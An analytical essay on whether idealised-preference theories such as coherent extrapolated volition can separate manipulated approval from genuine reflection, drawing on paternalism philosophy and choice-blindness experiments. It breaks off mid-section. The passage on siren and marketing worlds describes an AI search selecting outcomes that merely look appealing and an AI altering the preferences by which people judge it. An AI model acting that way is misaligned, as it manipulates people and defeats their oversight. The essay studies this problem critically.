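# Can idealised preferences tell manipulated approval from genuine reflection?

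## What idealised preferences are and how manipulation can enter them

An idealised preference is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as fuller information, clearer reasoning and more time to reflect. Some philosophers use idealised preferences to define what is good for someone. Some writers on AI have proposed that advanced AI systems should aim to satisfy them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), for example, recommended theories of this kind for machine ethics after arguing that human values are complex and hard to specify. Manipulation is a problem for all such theories, because someone whom an authority has manipulated into approving an outcome may still approve of it after long and careful reflection, and the approval then looks just like an idealised preference.

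### Why theorists idealise

People can ask for the wrong thing because they are mistaken about the facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request but not help him.

Yudkowsky offers four ways of stating what has gone wrong. Fred is disappointed when he opens box A, and box B would have made him happier. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B, but would have been satisfied if he had. He wanted the box with the diamond, and picked A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

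All four tests favour box B, so it makes no difference here which one a theorist adopts, but they are different tests. Disappointment and hindsight depend on Fred's attitudes after the choice, while his wish for a diamond and what he would have picked had he known depend on his attitudes before it. Suppose someone changed Fred's tastes after he chose box A, so that he loved empty boxes by the time he opened it. He would be satisfied and regret nothing, even though he had chosen box A to get a diamond.

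Extrapolation is the procedure for working out an actual person's idealised preferences. With the two boxes, the step is so short that people skip it and say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks him what the code of a safe AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of teaching, new skills, answers to moral questions he cannot yet frame, and perhaps greater intelligence. Different courses of history would produce Freds who wrote different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. A teacher who guided Fred through these changes would have far more room to affect his answer than someone who only tells him which box to open.

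Moral philosophers had been idealising preferences for more than a century by then. A LessWrong post by the user crazy88 and a co-author, which compares these philosophers' theories with Yudkowsky's proposal, starts with a person who wants to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. His good could be defined as whatever he would want if fully informed, but this definition fails in small cases. A person who wants to see a film has reason to look up the session times, but his fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Ideal-adviser theories therefore ask what the informed version would advise the actual person to pursue. Henry Sidgwick (1874) considered what a person would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. For John Rawls (1971), a person's good was the plan he would choose after careful reflection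 on the facts and on what carrying it out would be like. John Harsanyi (1982) added that the person must reason with the greatest possible care and be in a suitable state of mind. Peter Railton (1986) asked what the person, if fully informed and free of error, would want his actual self to want. As stated, none of these formulas includes a condition on how the person acquired the desires that the adviser inherits.

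### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI initially act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes would agree on. He describes these as the wishes we would have under four conditions. One is that we "knew more", which covers the case of Fred and the boxes. Another is that we "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. For example, a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

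The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that a person disowns. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

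Finally, the wishes are those we would have if we "had grown up farther together". People don't form their views in isolation, so the extrapolation has to include a simulation of people influencing one another. Yudkowsky wanted this partly for accuracy and partly because he thought some social forces make people nicer.

The AI then acts where the resulting wishes cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak, confused one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky adds rough measures of how uncertain an extrapolation has become. Asked how anyone would carry it out, he described building a detailed model of each mind and simulating what the person would think with new knowledge, after a year of reflection, or after fifty more years of growing up. This makes what a person would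 end up wanting a question of fact, which an AI could try to answer approximately.

crazy88 and the co-author draw two distinctions between CEV and its philosophical relatives, and both affect where manipulation can do damage. A philosopher can specify an idealised person by listing traits, such as knowing everything and never reasoning badly. An extrapolated person is the result of a process that begins with somebody actual and puts them through changes, so anyone who can affect the beginning or the changes can affect the result. (Some ideal-adviser theories extrapolate in this sense too.)

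The theories also differ in purpose. Ideal-adviser theories usually define what is good for a person, whereas CEV is a technique for finding that out and can be useful without being perfectly accurate. If the adviser's preferences define a person's good, an engineered preference that survives idealisation is part of that good unless the definition excludes it. If extrapolation only measures a person's good, the engineered preference can be a measurement error, but then somebody has to say what the correct result would have been.

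### The valley

Suppose an authority wants to resettle the 1,000 adults of a valley in a town, and 200 of them approve. For ten years it runs classes that praise town life and a news service that reports floods in the valley and new clinics in the town, but never floods in the town or new clinics in the valley. It gives honours and good jobs to residents who speak up for the move. After the ten years, 900 of the same 1,000 adults approve. At least 700 of them have changed their minds, and they say they are glad they did.

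How to interpret those 700 depends on how the authority influenced them. Persuasion offers people reasons that they can weigh and reject. Coercion makes people comply through threats or force, and may not change what they want. Manipulation influences people's beliefs, desires or choices by bypassing or subverting their reasoning. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and some emphasise trickery or pressure instead.

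The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Joseph Raz, who says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This makes manipulation the harder case for idealised preferences. If the authority had sent soldiers to move the 1,000 people, of whom 200 approved, anyone could have learned that the other 800 objected by asking them, whereas the programme changes the answers people give when asked.

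According to Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who are quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, influence becomes manipulation when the influencer stops trying to convince in good faith and sets out to "engineer the needed assent". Engineered endorsement is endorsement that an agent secures in this way, by means other than giving good reasons. Some of the 700 may not fit this description, because the valley may really flood, and a resident who learned this in class and drew her own conclusion had a good reason to change her mind. The total of 900 does not show how many residents are like her. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) says that telling manipulation apart from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult.

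The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and peer pressure, from the global manipulation that writers on free will imagine, in which someone reprograms most of a person's mind at once. The valley programme uses ordinary means, but over ten years they might change a resident's outlook almost as thoroughly.

### Three points of entry

Suppose somebody tries to settle the matter by extrapolating the residents' preferences instead of counting approvals. The programme can corrupt the result through the people the extrapolation starts with, the influences it simulates, and the approval it records at the end.

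An extrapolation that starts in year ten starts with people the programme has already shaped. If the programme had given them only false beliefs, better information would undo the damage, as it does for Fred. But it may also have changed what they care about, so that they now find farm life shameful, and no fact about boxes or floods would correct that. A pill that rewrote their values overnight would raise the same problem. The residents' wish to be better people would not reliably solve it, because the classes may have taught them what a better person is like. Yudkowsky accepts that extrapolation has to start from the current self, and that an AI can learn what counts as "wiser" only from people's own judgement of wisdom. He would have the AI check whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what Fred's volition recommends. But most residents in year ten would say that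 their fondness for the town should count.

Starting from the residents as they were before the programme avoids this, but the extrapolation must still simulate how they would develop, including what they read, whom they talk to and who praises them. The programme is a predictable part of their next ten years. A simulation that includes it will produce 900 approvals again, and leaving it out requires a judgement about which influences belong in the simulation. Yudkowsky allows for such a judgement. He writes that CEV may treat some "memetic dynamics", meaning ways in which ideas spread, as not worth extrapolating. He gives the example of the search for the most appealing trash-talk television, but no rule for deciding which other dynamics to exclude.

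The same problem arises when the influence comes from the AI. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, one cannot simply ask an AI to predict what civilisations will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI itself affects the answer. Even if the AI stood back, people might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. Yudkowsky had described a similar loop in 2004. CEV predicts a future that its own output strongly shapes, and he was still working out how to keep the calculation from recursing infinitely. The authority in the valley can exploit this loop by asking what residents will want in ten years and then bringing about the answer it prefers.

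Arbital's remedy is to specify which directions of change count as progress, such as learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This rules out changes brought about by the honours and jobs, which involve none of these. It works less well for the news service, because a resident who has read ten years of accurate reports about floods and clinics has learned new facts, even though somebody else chose which facts she learned.

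The 900 residents approve at the end and look back without regret, so they pass the hindsight test that Fred fails with box A. CEV also relies on foreseen regret as a safeguard. Yudkowsky writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". A programme that succeeds in making people glad doesn't trigger this safeguard, because there is no later regret to foresee.

In the discussion under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky wrote that an addicted version of himself would think heroin a great idea, but that he did not want this predictable craving to count as a reason to give him heroin. He suggested letting a person's current values judge future experiences, including the experience of having new desires satisfied. This gives the right answer about heroin, but it also lets the current self veto changes that might be improvements. A resident who had never thought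 about leaving the valley might veto a move that would serve her well. Yudkowsky granted that his suggestion moved part of the problem to the question of how to construct the volition.

### Legitimacy and detection

What makes a preference change legitimate is a separate question from how anyone could tell whether a particular change is legitimate. A change is legitimate if the process behind it gives no reason to discount the new preference. Answering either question can leave the other open. Someone might hold that the residents' change of mind was legitimate only if they had heard both sides, but be unable to find out in year ten what they had heard. An inspector might notice that at least 700 people had moved towards the answer the authority wanted, and have reason to be suspicious without any account of what would make the change illegitimate.

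A philosopher defining a person's good can perhaps accept a standard that nobody can apply, but an AI designer cannot. According to Arbital, the designer has to give the system a question it can compute, and the word "right" does not provide one. Neither does "legitimate", until someone specifies what evidence would determine whether something is legitimate.

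## Why later approval is weak evidence that a change was legitimate

The authority in the valley can defend its programme by pointing to the 900 residents who now approve of moving to the town. It may say that it has wronged nobody if the people it influenced are glad. Parents, teachers and doctors use the same argument when they say "you'll be glad I did it", and they are often right. They all infer that a change was acceptable when it was made because the person is glad afterwards, but whether that follows depends on why the person is glad.

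### Consent after the fact

In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin asks when it is acceptable to interfere with people's liberty for their own good. He argues that parents may do so, and sometimes must, because children lack some of the capacities needed for rational decisions, such as a young child's ability to put off a pleasure for long. Dworkin places a moral limit on this power, comparing a parent's interference to a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of it. He calls the basis of the wager "future-oriented consent", which depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now.

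Dworkin is more careful with adults. He prefers to admit that interfering with an irrational adult takes away freedom, though some philosophers have argued that it doesn't, because it only carries out what that adult would want if fully rational. He asks instead which protections fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses. He puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and requires them to choose the least restrictive means.

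Dworkin appeals to later approval in his example of a man who knows the risks of driving without a seat belt but thinks fastening it is too much trouble. When we say that the man gives the inconvenience too much weight, Dworkin argues, part of what we mean is that he would admit this after a serious accident. Dworkin observes that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values. He also doesn't think the later attitude should always take priority. Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says when he hears the Sirens. The crew may disregard his change of mind because it is the change he wanted to guard against.

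Carter (1976), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a fuller theory on actual consent. She accepted consent given before or after the interference, unless the interference itself had produced it. Without this restriction, a surgeon could justify any brain operation that left the patient approving of it.

A rule that excludes consent produced by the intervention itself is hard to state precisely. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses John Rawls's case of a psychiatrist considering a treatment that will make a patient give up a philosophical belief. The patient will later accept both her new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thinks this does nothing to justify the treatment. Howard agrees that something is wrong if the psychiatrist can only explain her later gladness by saying that he treated her, since this gives a cause of her gladness but no justification for the treatment.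 But Howard thinks Rawls dismisses her approval too quickly. Piano lessons also help produce the tastes that lead an adult to approve of the lessons, and a patient might develop new values over time and be able to defend them with independent reasons. Anyone who wants to exclude consent that the intervention produced must therefore say which ways of producing it are objectionable, and later approval was supposed to make that unnecessary.

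Consent also differs from gladness, as Chwang (2009) points out in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. Suppose hoodlums knock a traveller out, and she misses a plane that later explodes. She is glad she missed it, but she may still think the hoodlums did wrong and demand compensation. People can also consent to things they don't want, such as dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant. Chwang takes the attitude behind consent to be not minding, in the sense of giving up any right to press charges or seek compensation. On this account, the 900 approvals in the valley establish less than the authority claims. A resident may be glad to live in town and still object to ten years of slanted news, so a survey would need questions about the programme as well as the move.

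Chwang defends later consent by comparing it with earlier consent. Nostalgia can make people judge what others did to them too kindly, just as wishful thinking can make them agree too readily beforehand. Both are objections to uninformed consent, whether people give it before or after the intervention. This answers the worry about nostalgia well, but later consent is more vulnerable than earlier consent to being engineered, because someone who relies on later consent can use the intervention itself to produce it.

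### Harman on being glad later

The argument from later approval can fail even when nobody manipulates anyone. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case in which it works. She is choosing between working on a paper and seeing a film one evening, realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she works, and concludes that she should work. The same reasoning fails in two other cases. In one, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, are deciding whether he should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult with a character shaped by deafness, and they will love him as he is and be glad of their choice. In the other, a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child reasons that she will love the child and won't wish that she had waited.

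Later approval is easy to discount when it is unreasonable or misinformed. A drug might make someone happy with terrible choices, or an explorer might come home pleased because misleading evidence suggests she has made a discovery. Harman sets these cases aside for that reason. The parents and the young mother are neither unreasonable nor misinformed. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer a world that contains her child.

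Harman suggests that the reasoning rests on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably expects that she will have it later, that it will be reasonable then, and that she will be no worse placed to know the facts or judge what is valuable. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, on which you should treat your future self's opinion as an expert's if she will know at least as much as you do. Harman replies that beliefs are always meant to be true, and the truth stays the same, while what it is reasonable to prefer changes with the people we love and with who we are. At fourteen the girl doesn't yet love a child whose existence depends on her choice, so she lacks the reason that her older self will have. Her later preference can therefore be reasonable then without being reasonable now.

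Harman's example of the Army Reserves is closer to the valley. A recruit likes her laziness and her habit of challenging authority, but she knows service will make her tough and respectful, and that she will then value those traits. Harman thinks this expected approval is also a poor argument for joining, although it looks better than the others. The recruit's approval would come from the character the army had given her.

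In several of these cases the person will be glad whichever way she chooses. If the girl waits, she will later have a different child, Tommy, and be glad that she waited. The same reasoning would then support both conceiving now and waiting. Harman thinks it would still be unreasonable to conceive at fourteen, which counts against the reply that the girl can't go wrong. Asking which choice would leave her more glad doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can only just manage. A fifth would make the whole family worse off, but Mary would be more intensely glad of the child than she would ever be of having stopped at four. For the same reason, the warmth of the residents' approval doesn't support the authority's case. The authority could perhaps have run the opposite programme, with honours for farmers and reports of crime in the town, and had 900 people thankful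 that they stayed.

A simpler diagnosis would be that nobody can justify an act by an attitude that exists only because of the act. Caspar Hare suggested this to Harman, and it is close to Carter's restriction. Harman replies that it might miss some cases. Suppose an act is the best one available, but the agent will prefer to have refrained whether or not she does it. Her preference doesn't depend on her choice, yet it still misleads her. The reply works only if some aversions of this kind are reasonable, and Harman leaves open whether any are.

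Howard disputes the claim that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many members of the Deaf community reject. Harman's objection to the principle needs only the weaker claim that Stevie's parents are not required to prefer deafness for him. Howard's own example avoids the dispute. The writer A. J. Liebling reported that an old clown of the Fratellini family blessed his father on television for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the father could not have justified this by predicting his son's gratitude, because he was deliberately limiting his son's options and the gratitude might be an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to the options that remained. The father could not tell in advance whether his son would truly value clowning or only make the best of it.

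Howard's remedy is to predict the attitudes that would follow from each option. If the father leaves the boy's legs alone, the boy will be glad of that too, and nobody will have grounds to suspect his gladness. The comparison therefore favours leaving his legs alone. It doesn't settle Stevie's case, because he would reasonably be glad either way, so his parents have to decide on other grounds. It gives the authority in the valley little support, because 800 of the 1,000 adults did not approve of moving when the programme began, and many of them might have been just as content to stay.

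They also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Harman thinks future gladness is normally a good reason to believe one should do something, unless the person knows of a fact that defeats it. Howard thinks it is no reason at all until someone shows what further fact it indicates. Harman's rule seems right for the evening spent on the paper, because only the quality of the choice is likely to affect how she feels about it. Howard's rule is better for the valley, because whoever cites the approval also chose the influences that led to it.

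### Conversions, drugs and pills

In *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), Ronald Dworkin considered whether a state can improve people's lives by making them live in a way that they later come to endorse. He held that it cannot if its methods reduce their ability to consider the merits of the change reflectively. In his view, threats of punishment damage critical judgment in this way, so even a sincere conversion that results from them is not genuine endorsement and does not support the claim that the state has made the person's life better.

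This test handles threats and brainwashing well. It also applies to a resident who has learned to feel such shame about farming that she can no longer think about staying. It is less clear how the test applies to the slanted news service, whose readers may reason as well as ever. If slanted news counts as damaging their critical judgment because it makes them less able to consider the merits of the move, then every editor who leaves something out also damages critical judgment to some degree.

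In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines someone offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which he will always supply. The drug gives no pleasure and doesn't impair your judgment, and the desire hurts only if it goes unsatisfied for an hour or so. If a life goes better the more strong desires it satisfies, the addiction is a great benefit, because it adds a satisfied desire every day. Few people would accept the offer. Parfit responded by counting people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction even if the supply never failed.

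An addict who still wishes she were free of the drug can object to it. A stronger intervention would remove that wish too. The LessWrong essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines a pill that would replace his deepest desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. In the essay's version, Arneson is happily married and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would make him abandon all of them and read science obsessively. He would be happier, hold no false beliefs about his life, and not want to reverse the change. By stipulation, he would do better on every general measure of subjective well-being, including his preferences about his life as a whole, so Parfit's response to the drug gives no reason to refuse the pill.

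According to the essay, taking the pill could still be worse for Arneson if he would rather honour the attachments he has. If he refuses it, the desires it would have created never exist, so nobody frustrates them. A defender of the pill might compare him to a child who ignores what he will want later, but a child who neglects his teeth will have toothache and regret it. Arneson himself is less troubled by the pill. He thinks that if a friend swallowed one by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. Even on his view, the friend's contentment afterwards would not show that the pill had done him good.

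### The evidence from one resident

The valley residents are less extreme than the pill-taker, and some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons. Bayes' rule gives a way of working out how much one resident's approval should count. Let W mean that she would approve of the move after reflection that the programme did not control, and let A mean that she approves now. Then

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / [P(A | W) × P(W) + P(A | not W) × P(not W)]

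The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the probability of W, that she would approve after free reflection, is 0.3 before she gives her opinion. Without engineering, she approves with probability 0.9 if W is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' rule gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, so her approval more than doubles the probability of W.

Now suppose that the programme has run for ten years. It raises the first probability slightly, to 0.95, and the second one from 0.2 to 0.90. The rule now gives 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.63), or about 0.31. Her approval has hardly moved the estimate from 0.3, because she would very probably approve whether or not W was true. The same calculation can be done for a resident who disapproves:

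| | Probability of W if she approves | Probability of W if she disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| No engineering | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Engineering | 0.31 | 0.18 |

On these figures, engineered approval is almost no evidence for or against the move, so an observer should return to whatever was reasonable to think before asking her. Her disapproval, which the programme was meant to prevent, would still be evidence against the move, lowering the estimate from 0.30 to 0.18.

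An observer may not know whether there was any engineering. If the probability of engineering is one half, independent of whether W is true, her approval raises the probability of W to about 0.42. It also raises the probability of engineering to about 0.69, because approval is much more common with the programme. On these figures, we would expect about 915 of 1,000 residents to approve with the programme and 410 without it, although only 300 would approve after free reflection in either case. Asking more of her neighbours adds less evidence than it seems to, since the same programme has influenced them all.

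The parents in Harman's examples fit the same pattern, though no one manipulated them. A mother who loves her child will almost certainly be glad she had him, whether or not it was wise to have him at fourteen, so her gladness is little evidence that it was wise.

The calculation estimates what the resident would approve of after free reflection, but legitimacy depends on how her mind was actually changed. Even if reading a balanced account of both places would have led her to favour the town, the authority might instead have won her approval by offering her sister a job.

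### Searching for approval

Approval can also lose its value without any intent to manipulate, if someone searches many possible outcomes for ones that people would approve of. In the LessWrong post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined using an AI to search possible future worlds for one that people would judge to be good. People can inspect only some features of a world, so a world can do well by being attractive in those features. Armstrong used the term "siren worlds" for those designed to look as attractive as possible while hiding something terrible. What he called "marketing worlds" involve no such malice, but the search still selects them because they are good at appealing to the people who judge them.

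Suppose that an AI examines 10,000 plans for the valley, and that the residents would approve of 100 of them after free reflection. Suppose 10 per cent of those 100 plans, and 1 per cent of the other 9,900, would leave at least 95 per cent of residents glad. A search for plans that meet this 95 per cent threshold would find 109, of which only 10 are among the original 100. A plan that deserves approval is ten times as likely to meet the threshold as one that does not, but the plans that don't deserve approval are so numerous that they make up about 91 per cent of the results.

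Armstrong recommended searches that are more constrained and less thorough. A committee that drew up five ordinary resettlement plans would probably not include one that worked by making farmers ashamed of farming, whereas a search through every possible plan would. The committee might also miss the best plan. Yudkowsky's safeguard of foreseen regret has the same weakness, since a thorough search would also find the outcomes that are good at preventing regret. (An AI that can alter the preferences by which people will judge it has further opportunities of this kind.)

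### When people are right to be glad

Education, parenthood and recovery from illness also change what people value, and many people are right to be glad of them. *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins 2019) describes Sharon, a talented painter with recurrent major depression. Sharon has come to see her illness as something she must endure to be creative, and is even a little proud of it. A medication would end the depressions, but it would also alter her personality, and she would give up her career as an artist. She would find equally fulfilling work and could sustain loving relationships, which her illness now prevents. Hawkins stipulates that Sharon would look back on the change as an excellent choice. The medication would plausibly be good for her, although she doesn't want it and would not now see the resulting life as good for her. A rule that dismissed every approval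 caused by the change itself would also dismiss Sharon's.

But Sharon's approval does not seem to be what makes the change good. Someone could have given her the reasons for it beforehand: the depressions would stop, and she could work and love more steadily. Hawkins favours the view that the best choice for a person is the one that leads to the most welfare in her future, whatever she wants now. Hawkins accepts that, without some qualification, this view counts too many radical changes as good. Later approval can't be that qualification, because Arneson would be just as pleased with his pill as Sharon is with her change.

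Ordinary paternalism works in a similar way. Howard notes that a parent's real reasons for piano lessons might be that musical literacy is valuable and that the child has nothing better to do on Wednesday afternoons. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains that, for John Stuart Mill, the ignorance of someone about to walk into danger justifies restraining them temporarily, but only if there is no time to warn them. The rescuer can therefore know whether he was right to intervene without waiting for thanks.

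Later approval is some evidence, because people who have been through a change know things about it that nobody could have told them beforehand. A patient who has taken a medication for five years can describe what it is like, and an adult can say whether childhood piano lessons were worth the time. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on testimony about the value of parenthood. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their own children exist. One way to address this is to ask parents about their work, sleep and friendships, and to give less weight to whether they are glad.

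Later approval may also settle a complaint. If Chwang is right about consent, a grown child who doesn't mind what her parents did has given up any claim against them, even if they chose badly. Chwang says one of the most serious objections to his view is that later consent would license mind control. The objection is serious because an intervener who can make someone not mind what he did to her can excuse himself.

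Later approval is most useful as evidence when it might not have been given. Gerald Dworkin's parent bets on the child's later approval and can lose, since many adults still resent what their parents made them do. Their resentment gives other parents a reason to reconsider. The authority in the valley spent ten years making sure that people would approve, so their approval is weaker evidence that the change was legitimate.

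## Experiments on whether people notice that their views were induced

Since the 900 approvals in the valley are weak evidence, an observer could instead ask the residents whether the view is their own and how they came to hold it. If people could usually tell that someone else had given them a view, an extrapolation could leave out the views they disowned. Psychologists have tested this by secretly influencing people's views, or altering the record of those views, and checking whether people notice.

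### Choice blindness

People often fail to notice when they are given something other than what they chose, which psychologists call choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment. Participants looked at pairs of faces, picked the one they found more attractive, and explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, and had still not detected 70 per cent after the experiment ended. Some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

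People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, therefore tried the method on moral opinions. They approached people walking through a park in Sweden, and 160 agreed to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over some of the statements. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of those statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked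 each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the slip had reversed.

Participants caught 34 per cent of the reversed principles and 49 per cent of the reversed issues as they read them. Those who did usually assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The researchers then explained the trick and asked whether anything had felt wrong, and these late reports raised the totals to 44 and 50 per cent. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters, who judged the transcripts without knowing which answers had been altered, agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

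Participants might have noticed a reversal but kept quiet out of embarrassment, so Hall and colleagues told them that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. They also think the last debriefing question encouraged people to claim they had noticed when they hadn't. The size of the undetected reversals counts against the possibility that participants had no real opinions to begin with. These reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed 31 per cent of the reversals that turned a 1 into a 9 or a 9 into a 1. They noticed the rest, so a strong opinion on the particular question helped somewhat, but people who described their moral opinions in general as strong did no better than anyone else.

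Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick on voters near the end of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign. They analysed results from 160 voters in Malmö and Lund. Each marked a voting intention on a 100 mm line between the left and right coalitions, then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original. The other 47 kept their own answers. The experimenter asked everyone to explain several answers, added up the score with them, and asked again how they intended to vote.

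The voters corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain. This left 92 per cent of the manipulated group with a total that contradicted their voting intention, and all of them accepted it as theirs. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false score, while the control group's moved 1.7 mm towards their true score. Hall and colleagues concluded that 48 per cent were "willing to consider a coalition shift", but this figure includes the 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after. Ten per cent switched sides, and another 19 per cent went from supporting a side to being undecided. About half of those who were unmoved said they had ignored the score because of their ideology or their past votes. A resident from an old farming family might resist the authority's classes for similar reasons.

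These results do not hold everywhere. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were also less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some people may sense that something is wrong without being able to report it. *Depolarizing American voters* found that voters given false feedback saw themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily".

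### Whether induced views last

The Swedish voters learned about the trick straight after the experiment, so nobody could find out how long their new views would have lasted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before telling participants. They ran their experiment twice at Lund University, with 140 and then 232 people. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 proposals on health care, education and the environment. The software moved two of their answers across the midpoint of the scale, and the experimenter then went over those two and two unaltered answers with them. Half the participants only confirmed where they stood, and the others also explained why. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

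Participants corrected 48 per cent of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50 per cent in the second. The table gives the share of answers that had crossed the midpoint by each later survey.

| Type of answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
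| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

A week later, after participants had gone back to their usual friends and news, more than two-fifths of the accepted answers were still on the wrong side. An earlier experiment with faces found no effect after a week.

The table overstates the trick's effect, because participants tended to accept alterations to answers they were unsure of, and people may drift more on such questions anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the software randomly selected which answers to alter. This comparison still shows an effect, though much of it faded within a week: on the 100 mm scale, the trick shifted answers by about 13 mm within minutes and 5 mm after a week in the first experiment, and by about 12 mm and 7 mm in the second.

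The participants who explained their answers are especially relevant to idealised preferences, because giving reasons is part of reflection. Among participants who accepted an altered answer, Strandberg and colleagues estimate that views had shifted after a week by about 20 mm for those who had given reasons and 10 mm for those who had only confirmed the answer. The experimenter offered no arguments, so participants had persuaded themselves. But those who gave reasons also corrected slightly more of the altered answers. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, giving reasons increased the shift measured within minutes by only about 3 mm, which could be chance. Explaining a view may help some people notice that it isn't theirs and make it last for those who don't notice.

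Howard gave some weight to whether Rawls's patient could defend her new values with independent reasons. But the Swedish participants could often defend views they had acquired minutes earlier from a sheet of paper, so an observer can infer little about where a view came from from someone's ability to defend it. The participants' reasons may still have been good, since someone who argues for the other side for the first time may come across a good argument. Strandberg and colleagues find it encouraging that people can support positions other than their own when politics is so polarised.

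The researchers also deny that their participants were irrational. On their account, people work out what they think partly from what they remember saying, so a false record of an answer is misleading evidence. If this is right, clearer reasoning would not be enough to undo the effect, because participants would still not know what they had originally answered. Participants who did better on a short test of analytical thinking were more likely to correct an altered answer, but the researchers found no sign that scores predicted how far people's views moved.

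People may not remember their earlier views accurately. Strandberg and colleagues cite research showing that when people's beliefs change, their memories of what they used to believe shift to match the new beliefs. A resident who opposed the move ten years ago could sincerely say that she had always rather liked the town.

### Asking experts to reflect

Trained participants might be better than ordinary ones at examining their own opinions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They varied the order and wording of moral problems instead of planting false answers. The philosophers would presumably agree that order and wording should make no difference.

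In the first set of problems, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. One version asks about flipping a switch to divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person, and another asks about pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Among respondents who saw the switch version first, 24 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw the push version first.

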